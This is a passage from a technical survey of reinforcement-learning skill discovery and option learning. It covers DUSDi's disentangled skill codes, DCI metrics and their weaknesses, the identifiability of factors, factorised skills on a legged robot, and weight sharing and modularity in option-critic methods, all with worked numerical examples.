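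The comparison favours the language method because its prompt identified the object as important, while Rho and colleagues gave the other methods every observation without any hint. A fairer comparison would give DIAYN's discriminator only the object's position, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with Ant's centre of mass. But the agent would then get no reward for approaching the object, a problem the two-stage prompt solves.

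Prompts could also restrict what the agent learned. When the prompt favoured the northern half of a plane, Ant's skills stayed in that half, and prompts for the south, east and west worked too. The robot arm moved objects into the intended half of the table but didn't cover all of that half.

After training, a separate network converts a description into a code. Given the sentence "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", the arm moved the object to approximately that position, and it reached six such goals without further training. A user can therefore select a skill by describing the intended result, which DIAYN's numbered codes don't allow. But the description covers only the end of the skill, because the language model describes single states. Rho and colleagues evaluated the finished skills by distance moved, area covered and performance on later tasks, not with the language model.

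### People as judges

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses human feedback during training to steer agents towards safe and useful skills. A person gives feedback by comparing two pieces of behaviour and choosing the one they prefer. This works poorly when people want several kinds of skill, because someone who prefers running to falling hasn't said whether they also want jumping.

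Their next paper, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), uses human labels instead. A person assigns a short segment of behaviour to a category, such as running, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. Part of the skill code specifies a category, and the agent earns extra reward when the predicted label matches it. The rest of the code allows variation within the category, such as different ways of running.

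The advantage of labels over comparisons grows with the number of categories. If half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four categories, a label identifies a relevant behaviour 50 percent of the time. A comparison is informative about a chosen category only when a specified segment of the pair belongs to it and the other does not, which happens 11 percent of the time. With 16 categories, the figure for labels is still 50 percent, but the figure for comparisons falls to 3 percent. In a flat circular room with up to 16 target sectors, agents trained on labels covered the sectors more evenly, while those trained on preferences had trouble even with four.

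Most of these labels came from a program that used task rewards to imitate a human judge. Even so, they show how rarely an agent's behaviour fits a given vocabulary. When Hussonnois and colleagues picked segments at random, the program assigned only 15 percent of a four-legged robot's segments and 2 percent of Hopper's to one of the four named categories. A person might have had other names for some of the rest, since the categories covered only the benchmark's own tasks. Using the label predictor to help select segments raised the share above 50 percent for every robot.

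In one experiment, the researchers themselves labelled 400 paths in the circular room, with four target sectors, in 12 sessions totalling about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those trained on simulated labels. The human and simulated labels disagreed 30 percent of the time, partly because the researchers often accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, which the program rejected.

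That disagreement is a reason for caution about any study that replaces people's judgements with a formula, especially since it arose in a task where the right answer is visible on a map. The labellers also knew the task and its categories in advance. They named paths they had just seen, and nobody asked them to predict where a given code would take the agent next.

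## DUSDi: skills that each change one part of the state

A label such as "running" describes a whole behaviour, so someone has to describe every kind of skill separately. If a skill code had several parts and each part always controlled the same thing, a person could learn what the parts do and work out what combinations of them would do. Hu and colleagues designed DUSDi (Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery) in 2024 to learn codes of this kind. Like DIAYN, it rewards skills that a classifier can recognise from the states they reach, but it applies this idea to one part of the state at a time.

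### One code component for each factor

Before training, someone has to divide the state into factors. In 2D Gunner, the simplest of the environments DUSDi was designed for, an agent moves around a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. The three factors are the agent's position, its ammunition and the state of the target. The skill code has one component for each factor, and each component takes one of five values. Training draws the three values independently, so there are 5³ = 125 skills. If each component affects only its own factor, 15 descriptions, one for each value of each component, cover all 125 skills.

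The agent maximises

Σ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ],

where Sᵢ is factor i, Zᵢ is its component and S₋ᵢ stands for all the other factors together. The first term makes each component easy to guess from its own factor, and the second penalises the agent if the other factors give it away.

The weight λ has to be below 1 because some factors can't change alone. Suppose a robot has a component that selects one of five places for a cup. The cup's position provides about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) of information about the component. But the hand has to carry the cup there, so the hand's position provides just as much information. With λ = 1, the two terms would cancel, and the robot would gain nothing by moving the cup. With λ = 0.1, the value that Hu and colleagues used in all their experiments, it still gains 1.45.

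### Two discriminators and a split value function

Each component has two discriminators. One guesses the component's value from its own factor, and the other guesses it from all the other factors. With q and q′ for the probabilities they give to the correct value, the reward at each step is

r = Σ [ log q(zᵢ|sᵢ) − λ log q′(zᵢ|s₋ᵢ) ].

For a single component with five values and λ = 0.1, this gives:

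| Own factor, q | Other factors, q′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chance) | 0.2 (chance) | −1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 (chance) | 0.06 |

The agent gains about 1.5 in reward when a skill component can be recognised from its own state factor, and only 0.15 more when the component can't be recognised from the other factors. The penalty may therefore matter less than it seems. The first term already discourages some entanglement, because if the ammunition component also moved the agent, the position component would be harder to guess from the agent's position. Hu and colleagues report no agents trained with λ = 0, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

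The penalty can also be too low, because a discriminator gives only a lower bound on mutual information. A lower bound is safe for a quantity the agent should increase but not for one it should reduce. If the second discriminator doesn't detect that a component affects another factor, the agent receives no penalty for that effect. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that upper bounds are harder to compute.

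When the state has many factors, the summed reward becomes noisy, and the agent can't easily tell which component produced which part of it. DUSDi therefore trains a separate value function for each component, using only that component's two reward terms, and adds the values together to update the policy. Splitting the value function made little difference in 2D Gunner, but in the two more complex environments the discriminators recognised the components much more accurately with it. Larger value networks barely helped the rival methods, so the extra capacity probably doesn't explain the improvement.

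The policy is still one network that receives the whole code. DUSDi separates the components' effects on the environment, which doesn't require separate weights.

### How DCI scores a code

To check whether their skills were disentangled, Hu and colleagues used DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018 for codes that describe images. DCI requires a list of known factors. For each factor, a predictor estimates the factor's value from the code, and the evaluator records how much each code component contributes to the prediction. These contributions form an importance matrix, with a row for each component and a column for each factor.

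Suppose a driving agent has two components and the matrix is:

| | Speed | Headlights |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Component 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The disentanglement score of a component is 1 minus the entropy of its row. The logarithm's base is the number of factors, here 2, so the entropy ranges from 0 to 1. The first row has an entropy of 0.47 and scores about 0.53. The second has an entropy of 0.72 and scores about 0.28, even though 80 percent of its importance is on the headlights. The overall score is the average of the rows' scores, weighted by each row's importance, which is 0.40 here.

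Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, after dividing each by its total. It is high when each factor is controlled by a single component. In the example, speed scores 0.32 and the headlights 0.50.

Informativeness is 1 minus the error of the predictors. For DUSDi, it measures how accurately a model can use the skill to predict which states the agent will visit (Appendix F). The discriminators used in training do the reverse, predicting skills from states. Of the three scores, informativeness is the closest to what an observer needs, although the observer here is a trained model. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the framework, points out that this score also depends on whether the predictor is powerful enough to use the information in the code.

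### Distinguishable skills can still be entangled

Hu and colleagues calculated DCI from 100,000 steps of behaviour in each environment, switching to a new random skill every 50 steps. They averaged the scores over three training runs. In Multi-Particle, a single controller moves ten agents, each of which can interact with only one of ten stations. In iGibson, a simulated robot moves around a room, looks at objects and switches appliances on and off with a remote control. The comparison method, multi-component DIAYN, uses the same divided code but rewards only the mutual information between the whole code and the whole state.

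| Environment | Score | DUSDi | Multi-component DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | Disentanglement | 0.864 | 0.016 |
| | Completeness | 0.864 | 0.024 |
| | Informativeness | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | Disentanglement | 0.705 | 0.002 |
| | Completeness | 0.750 | 0.003 |
| | Informativeness | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | Disentanglement | 0.833 | 0.017 |
| | Completeness | 0.834 | 0.019 |
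| | Informativeness | 0.854 | 0.752 |

With three factors, a score of 0.864 means that a typical component has about 97 percent of its importance on one factor, if the rest is split evenly. A score of 0.016 means about 42 percent, compared with 33 percent for an even split. DIAYN's training objective does not encourage components to take on separate roles, and they did not develop them.

Yet the informativeness scores are close. Someone who knows the whole DIAYN code can predict the resulting state almost as well as with DUSDi, but someone who knows only one component can predict almost nothing. DIAYN's skills are therefore distinguishable but not disentangled. In 2D Gunner, a person would have to memorise 125 entries for DIAYN and 15 for DUSDi. In Multi-Particle, where the code has ten components, they would have to memorise almost ten million for DIAYN and 50 for DUSDi.

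However, the informativeness scores could be misleadingly high for both methods. If the target is in the same state most of the time, a predictor can usually guess that state without looking at the skill code. The table gives no score for such a predictor, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.821 comes from the code.

### Problems with the metric

DCI's use of entropy can produce odd rankings. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a component can get a low score even if it captures one factor well and all the others equally poorly, which is the desired behavior. With ten factors, a component with importance 0.55 on one factor and 0.05 on each of the other nine scores 0.27. One that splits its importance 0.55 and 0.45 between two factors scores 0.70, although a person would probably say it controls two things. This might partly explain why DUSDi scores lowest in Multi-Particle,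 which has the most factors.

The importance matrix also depends on how the evaluator builds the predictors. According to *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), the scores are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth when the predictors are decision trees, a common choice. The paper proposes replacement scores based on information theory.

Other metrics include the Mutual Information Gap, which measures how much more information the most informative component carries about a factor than the second most informative one. The SAP score makes the same comparison using prediction errors. Modularity measures whether each component depends on at most one factor, not whether parts can be replaced. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) reports a difficult case, with two correlated factors, in which DCI detected that a code had mixed them up and most other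 metrics did not.

All of these metrics need someone to supply the correct factors, and DUSDi's evaluation uses the same factors as its reward. A high score therefore shows that training achieved its objective, much as a larger Hellinger distance did for the Hellinger regulariser. The score doesn't show that the factors were a good way to divide up the environment.

Suppose one component moves an agent east or west and another moves it north or south. Both components can score 1 if the evaluator uses east-west and north-south position as the factors. If the evaluator instead uses position along the two diagonals, each component affects both factors equally and scores 0, even though the agent behaves identically.

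A factor can also combine several things, as in iGibson, where one factor is the state of all the electric appliances. A component that both switched on the lamp and switched off the oven would have a perfect score, even though a person might see those as two separate changes.

### Do the components help with new tasks?

Tasks are a fairer test because they don't reward disentanglement itself. Hu and colleagues trained the skills for four million steps without a task, froze them, and then trained a high-level policy to choose a new code every 50 steps. They compared DUSDi on 13 tasks, with three runs each, against seven other methods that train before the task is known and an agent that learned each task from scratch.

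DUSDi clearly did best on tasks that required controlling several factors at once. In one Multi-Particle task, for example, the agents had to interact with their stations in a given order. In iGibson, the robot had to read instructions on a screen and then switch particular appliances on or off. DUSDi also beat the distance-based methods CSD and METRA on most tasks, although it used DIAYN's simpler reward.

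The paper explains this advantage by counting trials. With 125 unrelated skills, a high-level policy may have to try every one to find the best. If each skill instead combines three independent components with five values each, five trials are enough to see every value of every component, and the policy can infer how the other combinations would do. If the effect of one component depends on another, as when a hand moves a computer mouse, the policy has to try all 25 pairs of their values.

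In the Multi-Particle comparison, DIAYN would have needed 9,765,625 separate skills to match DUSDi's code, which was impractical, so the researchers gave it 4,096. In all the tasks, they used the version of DIAYN whose code is a single number. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of dividing the code from the benefit of giving each component its own factor.

DUSDi had no real advantage with a simulated walker, whose two tasks were to run at a set speed and to reach goal positions. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because both tasks mostly involve moving the body's centre of mass. That is only one of the three parts of the state that the code lets the user control separately, so the separate control is of little use here.

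Knowing what each component does also helps a designer. In Multi-Particle, the researchers used each part of the task reward to update only the components that could affect it, and the high-level policy learned much faster. In iGibson, they restricted the robot's position during skill training to the area around a whiteboard, and it learned various ways of wiping the board. The researchers kept the skill policy frozen, so they didn't test whether one component can be retrained alone.

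### Why someone has to supply the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an agent can't determine the factors from observations alone.

The simplest example has two independent quantities, x and y, each following the standard bell curve. Now define

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

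The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so any images generated from x and y could equally have come from u and v. But changing x alone changes both u and v, so a code that is perfectly disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. A method given only the images has no basis for choosing between the pairs. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one.

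Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, also says that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. But the method then needs assumptions that fit the data, including some basis for preferring x and y over u and v.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to produce disentangled codes. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true factors, and no evidence that more disentangled codes reduced the data needed for later tasks.

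DUSDi avoids the problem because it receives the factors as input. Even without a task reward, the list of factors is human guidance, and it is the most valuable part for a reader. Component 2 is readable because someone labeled factor 2 "ammunition" before training began.

A person doesn't have to supply the factors directly. In two Multi-Particle tasks, Hu and colleagues replaced the list with 64-by-64-pixel images and used a separately trained encoder to extract factors from them. The agents did about as well as before, though this moves the assumptions into the encoder. Agents also have an advantage over the image models in the theorem because they can act. An agent that can switch on the headlights without changing its speed has some evidence that the two are separate factors. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) uses this idea to look for state variables that an agent can control independently.

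### Side effects that carry no information

A skill component can have low mutual information with a part of the state and still affect it. Suppose one component controls a car's speed, but every value of it also switches off the headlights. The lights are off whichever value the agent chooses, so their mutual information with the component is 0 and DUSDi imposes no penalty. DCI wouldn't detect the problem either, because the component doesn't help predict lights that are always off.

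Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, therefore penalise the change itself. Each of their skills has a set of target variables, and a side effect is any other variable that differs between the start and the end of the skill. The reward is

(skill reward for the target variables) − (penalty for side effects).

The skill reward can come from DIAYN, Variational Intrinsic Control or a distance-based method. A component of 0 means the skill should leave the corresponding variable alone. DUSDi reserves no value for this, so an observer can't ask for a change only in speed without knowing which headlight value matches the headlights' current state.

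With this change, skills reached about three times as many different states as the original versions in the same number of steps through the skill library. Colaço Carr and colleagues also compared their method with DUSDi on two tasks in which side effects were undesirable, and theirs learned faster and performed better at the end. Those tasks suit a method that penalises side effects directly, but they are also the tasks for which one would want disentangled skills.

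### Separate controls on a real robot

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained factorised skills in simulation and transferred them to ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, without further training. The user chooses the factors, such as position, turning rate, body height and tilt, and which reward to use for each. An operator set the skill components by hand to make the real robot walk while pitching its body, or turn while crouching. This directly shows that people can use the components separately, although the researchers show it in pictures and don't report how often a command changed a factor it wasn't meant to change.

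In simulation, they measured how widely the skills spread over positions and turning rates, then used the frozen skills to navigate rough ground. A DUSDi-like version used DIAYN for both factors.

| Rewards for the skills | Spread in position | Spread in turning | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no factors | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, no factors | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for each factor (DUSDi-like) | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
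| METRA for each factor | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |

A hand-tuned walking controller reached 87 percent of the goals. Dividing the state was almost useless here with DIAYN alone, because the robot's skills didn't take it far enough. The advantage came from choosing a suitable reward for each factor. METRA rewards distance, which suits position, while DIAYN rewards skills for being distinguishable, which suits a turning rate with a limited range. Success rates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the best combination, so the exact ranking of the others is uncertain.

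Cathomen and colleagues also added a "style" factor that rewards standing in a stable posture, and the operator can adjust its weight. With this factor, unwanted thigh contact fell from 4.04 to 0.03 percent of steps. The score for how easily the position skills could be recognised also rose, from 0.27 to 0.68.

The researchers also trained ANYmal-D on mirrored copies of its experience, since the robot is nearly symmetrical. This made the skills easier to interpret, because opposite codes produced opposite movements. Without the mirrored copies, the robot often favoured turning in one direction, and the relationship between codes and tilt angles was arbitrary. But adding the copies often lowered the METRA factors' scores, and the robot no longer learned to lift a single foot.

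Several problems arose that could affect any factorised code:

- **Ignored commands.** When the code stayed the same throughout each training episode, the robot tended to continue its first behaviour even after the operator changed the code. Changing codes during training fixed this.
- **Conflicting factors.** The researchers divided position into four quadrants and gave each its own component. The robot can't be in two quadrants at once, and adjustable weights for the components didn't resolve the conflict.
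- **Rare interactions.** When they added a box as a factor, the robot seldom learned to walk up to it and push. The pushing it did learn often relied on violent collisions.

Naming the box as a factor tells the agent what to control, but may not be enough for it to learn how. If the agent almost never touches the box, it gets little reward to learn from.

### Subgoals that ignore most of the state

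DUSDi needs its factors specified before training. The method in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) instead chooses a few relevant features for each new option while the agent explores. Learned subgoals often require the agent to recreate an entire earlier state, which this method aims to avoid. For example, a robot that has learned to grab a cup from a cluttered table shouldn't need the other objects to be in the same places next time.

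The method works as follows:

1. The agent explores until it finds a state that is much more novel than usual.
2. It compares this state with less novel ones from the same episode.
3. It divides the image into candidate features, such as objects, and estimates how much each contributed to the novelty. In simple environments, it replaces one feature at a time with its earlier version and checks whether the novelty falls.
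4. It builds a classifier that checks only the important features. The classifier tells the option when to stop and rewards it for getting there.

Suppose an agent picks up a key for the first time while standing near a blue door. If replacing the key removes most of the novelty and replacing the door doesn't, the new option ends whenever the agent has the key, whatever colour the door is.

These options also have initiation sets, which most latent skills lack. In the two simpler environments, an option can start only where the agent estimates a high enough chance of success. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent instead favours options that are likely to succeed.

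Bagaria and colleagues tested their agents on a grid with keys and doors, a taxi task and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with five runs each. Their agents did better in all three than two flat agents and a hierarchical agent that was identical except that its subgoals compared every pixel. An agent that reaches its subgoals more often also discovers more new ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower subgoals. To control for this, the researchers gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of novel states in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Over four runs, the agent with selected features scored about 1,100 on average, and the one that compared whole images scored 0.

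The boxes that mark the selected features let a person read these subgoals and see where an option ends. One classifier checks whether the player has the sword near two skulls. Another checks only the player's position on the screen, and it also recognised that position in rooms with different layouts and enemies.

The options are not disentangled in DUSDi's sense, because they are learned without its penalty for changing other factors. The classifiers don't check those factors, so an option for fetching a key may also open a door on the way. An observer knows what will be true when the option ends but not what else the agent will have changed.

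The list also grows to around 200 options in *Montezuma's Revenge* before levelling off. Some subgoals depend on things the agent can't control, such as moving enemies. Others include details that were probably coincidental when the agent discovered them. For example, one classifier responds to picking up a key while the player has exactly one life left, which is easy to understand but an odd skill to practise.

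## Shared networks and separate modules

DUSDi's skills have separate effects, but one network produces them all, so they may not be separate mechanisms that can be retrained or replaced one at a time. The same may be true of most options learned with neural networks, because they share every layer except the last.

Suppose a shared layer reduces the game screen to one number, h. Option 1's preference for moving up is h and option 2's is −h, while both have a preference of 0 for moving down. When h is 1.0, option 1 moves up with probability 0.73 and option 2 with probability 0.27. Option 1 then does well by moving up, and training changes the shared layer so that h rises to 1.2. The probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23. Option 2 now moves up less often, although it wasn't running. The Hellinger distance between the options rises from 0.34 to 0.40, so by that measure they look more separate.

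### A gradient for shared weights

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, pointed out that the option-critic's gradients assume that the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options have no parameters in common. This is true of tables but not of the deep networks that researchers train with these gradients. They therefore worked out one gradient for a single set of parameters θ that every part may use. When option o takes the agent from s to s′, the gradient adds up three terms:

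- **Intra-option policies:** Σ ∂π(a|s,o)/∂θ · Q(s,o,a)
- **Policy over options:** γ β(s′,o) Σ ∂μ(o′|s′)/∂θ · Q(s′,o′)
- **Termination functions:** −γ ∂β(s′,o)/∂θ · A(s′,o)

The important change is the factor β(s′,o) in the term for the policy over options. If the running option stops with probability 0.9 in a doorway and 0.05 in the middle of a room, the doorway counts 18 times as much as the middle of the room. Without this factor, the policy over options also trains in states where the agent rarely uses it, and in a shared network that training alters layers the options depend on.

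Riemer and colleagues compared the old and new gradients on seven Atari games, with eight options, a deliberation cost of 0.3 and ten runs per game. The table gives the average reward after 25 million steps in six of the games. The last column shows how long options lasted under the new gradient after 10 million steps.

| Game | Old gradient | New gradient | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 89 | 142 | 12.8 |
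| Asterix | 1,042 | 1,680 | 8.3 |
| Boxing | 33 | 91 | 32.4 |
| Jamesbond | 29 | 318 | 5.5 |
| Tennis | −19.9 | −13.1 | 242 |
| Tutankham | 0.8 | 128 | 1,266 |

(The paper's text calls the last figures terminations per step, but that number can't exceed 1, so they must be steps per termination.)

In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues raised the deliberation cost in stages from 0 to 1. Both gradients did equally well while the cost was 0, but the old gradient became unstable once it reached 1. This fits their explanation, because β matters little when every option stops after one step.

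The new gradient accounts for the shared weights but doesn't reduce the sharing. It is the best direction for the whole network, even if that changes option 5 to improve option 3. The main results don't show whether the eight options differed. In Tutankham, where an option lasted 1,266 steps on average, the agent may have used only one or two options per game.

### Training several options on the same experience

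Options can also become linked through their training data. The option-critic trains only the option that is running, so an option that does well early gets more practice and the agent picks it even more often. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, tried to prevent this by training every option on each step, weighted by the probability that it would have been in charge:

weight of o = β(s,ō) μ(o|s) + (1 − β(s,ō)) · [1 if o = ō, otherwise 0],

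where ō is the option that was running when the agent arrived. Suppose there are two options, option 1 stops with probability 0.2, and the policy over options picks either one half the time. Option 1 then gets a weight of 0.9 and option 2 a weight of 0.1.

The update to the intra-option policies uses the same action for all options. If the action did well, it becomes more likely under every option, which could make the options more alike. Klissarov and Precup therefore added a setting for how often to train all the options instead of only the running one. They measured how much the options differed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (also called the information radius).

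In four rooms, where each state and option pair had its own table entry, the options became more alike when every step trained all of them. Training all of them only some of the time made them more different. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, there was no clear relationship between how often all the options were trained and how much they differed. For the larger neural networks, Klissarov and Precup report how long options lasted and show examples, but they do not report the information radius.

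Performance improved more consistently. In four rooms, the new agents needed about half as many episodes as the option-critic to reach the same level. On three MuJoCo tasks that changed partway through training, they beat PPO and two other option methods over ten runs. In one of these tasks, a four-legged robot learned to walk forward before walls were added. In the pictured agent, one option moves the robot forward and the other steers it around the walls. Some runs still produced degenerate options.

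Klissarov and Precup also gave each option its own last two layers. Their method handled this better than the interest option-critic, a rival method with graded initiation sets. This is probably because an option with more weights of its own needs more experience, which their method provides by training it on other options' steps. Options that share data but not weights still influence each other during training, but the approach is promising for modularity because someone can later retrain one option without changing the rest.

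### Working out the options in hindsight

Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, went further by training options on stored recordings of earlier behaviour. Their method, HO2, ignores which option was running at the time and instead calculates, step by step, how likely each option is, given the termination functions and the policy over options. *MO2* (2022), which presents a later method built on HO2, attributes HO2's efficiency to this hindsight training and a strong underlying optimiser.

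In the original formula, an option also became more likely if it fitted the recorded actions. For example, if two options were equally likely, neither stopped, and the recorded action had probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, the options' own probabilities became 0.8 and 0.2. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that training worked better when the formula ignored how well each option fitted the actions, so that both options stayed at 0.5. The improvement was smaller when the recordings were recent. Old recordings come from earlier versions of the options, so they are a poor guide to what each option does now.

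Experiments with HO2 also show how much the division of labour depends on what the options can observe. The researchers trained three simulated bodies to go to one of three targets. In some agents, the options could observe which target to reach, and in others only the policy over options could. The table gives averages over five runs in which the agent was limited in how often it could switch options during training. Higher entropy means that the agent used its options more evenly. The clustering score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when an option's actions resemble each other more than they resemble another option's.

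| Body | Entropy, target known | Entropy, target hidden | Clustering, target known | Clustering, target hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 1.80 | 2.23 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Ant | 1.60 | 2.22 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Quadruped | 1.55 | 2.23 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Hiding the target led agents to use more of their options. The clustering scores also improved but stayed below 0, so a typical action was still at least as close to another option's actions as to its own option's. Wulfmeier and colleagues advise against treating the scores as absolute measures, because several options can carry out the same skill. This caution is fair, but it also means that some of the agents' options may have been near-copies of each other.

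The ball's options were easy to describe as rolling forward and turning left or right at different rates. Options for the legged bodies seemed to be shorter motor patterns. Limiting switches made options last longer without preventing the agents from reaching their targets. For example, it reduced the Ant's switch rate from 0.30 to 0.14 per step when the target was hidden from the Ant's options.

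### When one decision can change alone

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, asked what a learning algorithm needs in order to change one decision without disturbing the others. They studied single actions instead of options. For each action, a function calculates a "bid", which can be the action's probability or its estimated value.

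Their definition uses K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a string x. Two strings share the information

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

If the algorithmic mutual information between two strings is 0, up to a constant, knowing one string doesn't help to shorten the description of the other. Chang and colleagues apply this measure to the code of the learned functions and to the updates that training makes to them. They prove that the functions stay independent after each update if and only if they start out independent and the updates are independent of each other, given the current functions and the record of the episode.

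Nobody can compute K in general, so a test that needs no training takes its place. The test uses a graph of every quantity the algorithm calculates. An algorithm fails the test if two updates depend on a common intermediate quantity that the episode and current functions don't already fix.

| Learning method | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients, including PPO | No | The probabilities must add up to 1, which links all the actions |
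| Value learning from several steps of reward | No | Several decisions share the same sum of returns |
| Single-step value learning in a table, such as Q-learning | Yes, without cycles | Each update depends on its own next state |
| DQN | No | The updates pass, but the actions share weights |
| Single-step value learning with a network per action | Yes, without cycles | Neither the weights nor the updates are shared |

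A policy-gradient update links actions through their probabilities. If three actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent takes the most likely one with a bad result, a basic policy-gradient step of size 1 changes their preferences by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The other two actions become more likely even though the agent learned nothing about them. Tabular Q-learning would change only the value of the action taken.

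The option-critic fails this test for individual actions because it uses policy gradients and shared layers. The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to whole options. If two options had separate networks, each option's action probabilities would add up to 1 independently of the other's. The options would still be linked through the policy over options and any return they had both contributed to.

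### Changing the last of three decisions

In Chang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to pass through three rooms. Each room has several doors and a key that fits one of them. Only that door leads onwards, and choosing any other leaves the agent where it is. During training, the right doors are A, then B, then C, and the agent receives a reward only after going through C. Once it has learned this sequence, the key in the last room changes to fit door D. The agent should keep choosing A and B and replace C with D.

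At first, the agent goes through A and B and then tries C, which no longer works. PPO evaluates each decision partly by rewards from several steps later, so this failure also counts against A and B. Single-step value learning directly lowers only its estimate for C. The estimate for B may fall later because it depends on the best estimate in the next room.

Chang and colleagues compared PPO with the cloned Vickrey society, an algorithm that gives each action its own network, chooses the action with the highest bid, and passes their test. Both learned the original task at a similar speed, but after the change PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as the society. Giving PPO a separate network for each action reduced this to 6.1 times, but this version unlearned A and B and then had to learn them again.

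The cloned Vickrey society was also faster in the other eight transfer tasks, which changed different decisions or involved different sequences. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions changed. These results come from ten runs per task.

The theory explains this pattern only in part. It covers a single update, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the functions become dependent over many updates. It also assumes that an episode has no cycles, but an agent that tries the wrong door stays in the same room, which is a cycle. The cloned Vickrey society differs from PPO in other ways too, so the 6.1 can't be attributed to independent updates alone.

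Researchers could test directly whether an option is modular by removing it, retraining it while measuring the other options, and moving it alone to a new task. The same tests apply to options extracted from networks that were trained without options.

### Removing one option

To run this test, one would freeze all the options, prevent the agent from choosing one of them, and measure the return. One could then retrain the policy over options to see how well the remaining options compensate. In four rooms, an agent that loses the option for the north hallway should still be able to use the south hallway, and its return should fall only because the route is longer.

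The result has to include usage rates, because removing an option that never runs does not affect performance. Removing one of two copies does not affect it either. Removing a modular option should reduce performance where that option normally runs and nowhere else.

Neither Klissarov and Precup nor Wulfmeier and colleagues reports this test. Klissarov and Precup trained agents with two, four and eight options on a task where a robot stands up and then learns to walk. The agents' average scores were 617, 574 and 535, respectively. But each agent had the same number of options throughout training, so the scores don't show what happens when a trained agent loses an option.

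Their agents might do well at this test for the wrong reason, namely that their options duplicate each other. In the four-rooms example, options usually chose sensible actions even in states where the agent rarely used them. If one option were removed, another could probably replace it.

### Retraining one option and measuring the others

To test whether retraining one option changes the others, one would record every option's action probabilities in a fixed set of states, retrain one option for a new purpose, and record the probabilities again. The Hellinger distance between each option's old and new probabilities would be a suitable measure of change. It should be 0 for every option except the retrained one.

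Retraining one option leaves the others unchanged if the options share no weights or if their shared layers stay frozen. Freezing those layers limits the retrained option to the features they already provide. In both cases, the reassembled agent's return on the old task still needs to be measured, because another option may have relied on where the retrained one used to stop.

Klissarov and Precup don't report this test either, and neither do Wulfmeier and colleagues. The closest result comes from Chang and colleagues' experiment on forgetting. The correct actions were A and then C in one task, and B and then D in another. The agents learned A–C, switched to B–D, and then returned to A–C. The cloned Vickrey society relearned A–C with less than a tenth of the experience that PPO needed.

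In this case, PPO with separate networks did just as well as the cloned Vickrey society, so separate weights were enough to protect the old behaviour. They weren't enough in the three-room example. This may be because the A–C and B–D tasks use different actions, while the three-room example requires the agent to keep two decisions and change one. Replacing an option within a working agent is more like the three-room example.

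### Moving one option to a new task

Researchers have transferred whole sets of options more often than single ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied two robot problems, stacking blocks and catching a ball in a cup. In each, they trained options on all but the hardest task, then reused the set for that task. Limiting how often the agent could switch options clearly sped up learning on the hardest task, though it had made little difference when they trained options from scratch. When the options are already trained, switching less often leaves the policy over options with fewer choices to explore.

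The options were not entirely independent of the task, however. In the stacking problem, Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried removing the current task from the termination functions' inputs. This made training slightly faster at first but worsened final performance, so they kept the task as an input in their other multi-task experiments. The same intra-option policies could then work for several tasks, but each task had its own rule for when to stop an option.

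*Online Abstraction with MDP Homomorphisms for Deep Learning* (2018) compares transferring options with transferring network weights between puck-stacking tasks. Agents with options from earlier tasks did significantly better than agents that started from the old network's weights. An option for making a stack of two, for example, is useful when the new task requires two such stacks. The agents that started from the old weights sometimes got stuck, lifting the top puck off a stack of two and putting it back instead of adding a third. When the groupings of states were less accurate, agents with options did better in only three of five experiments, and not significantly.

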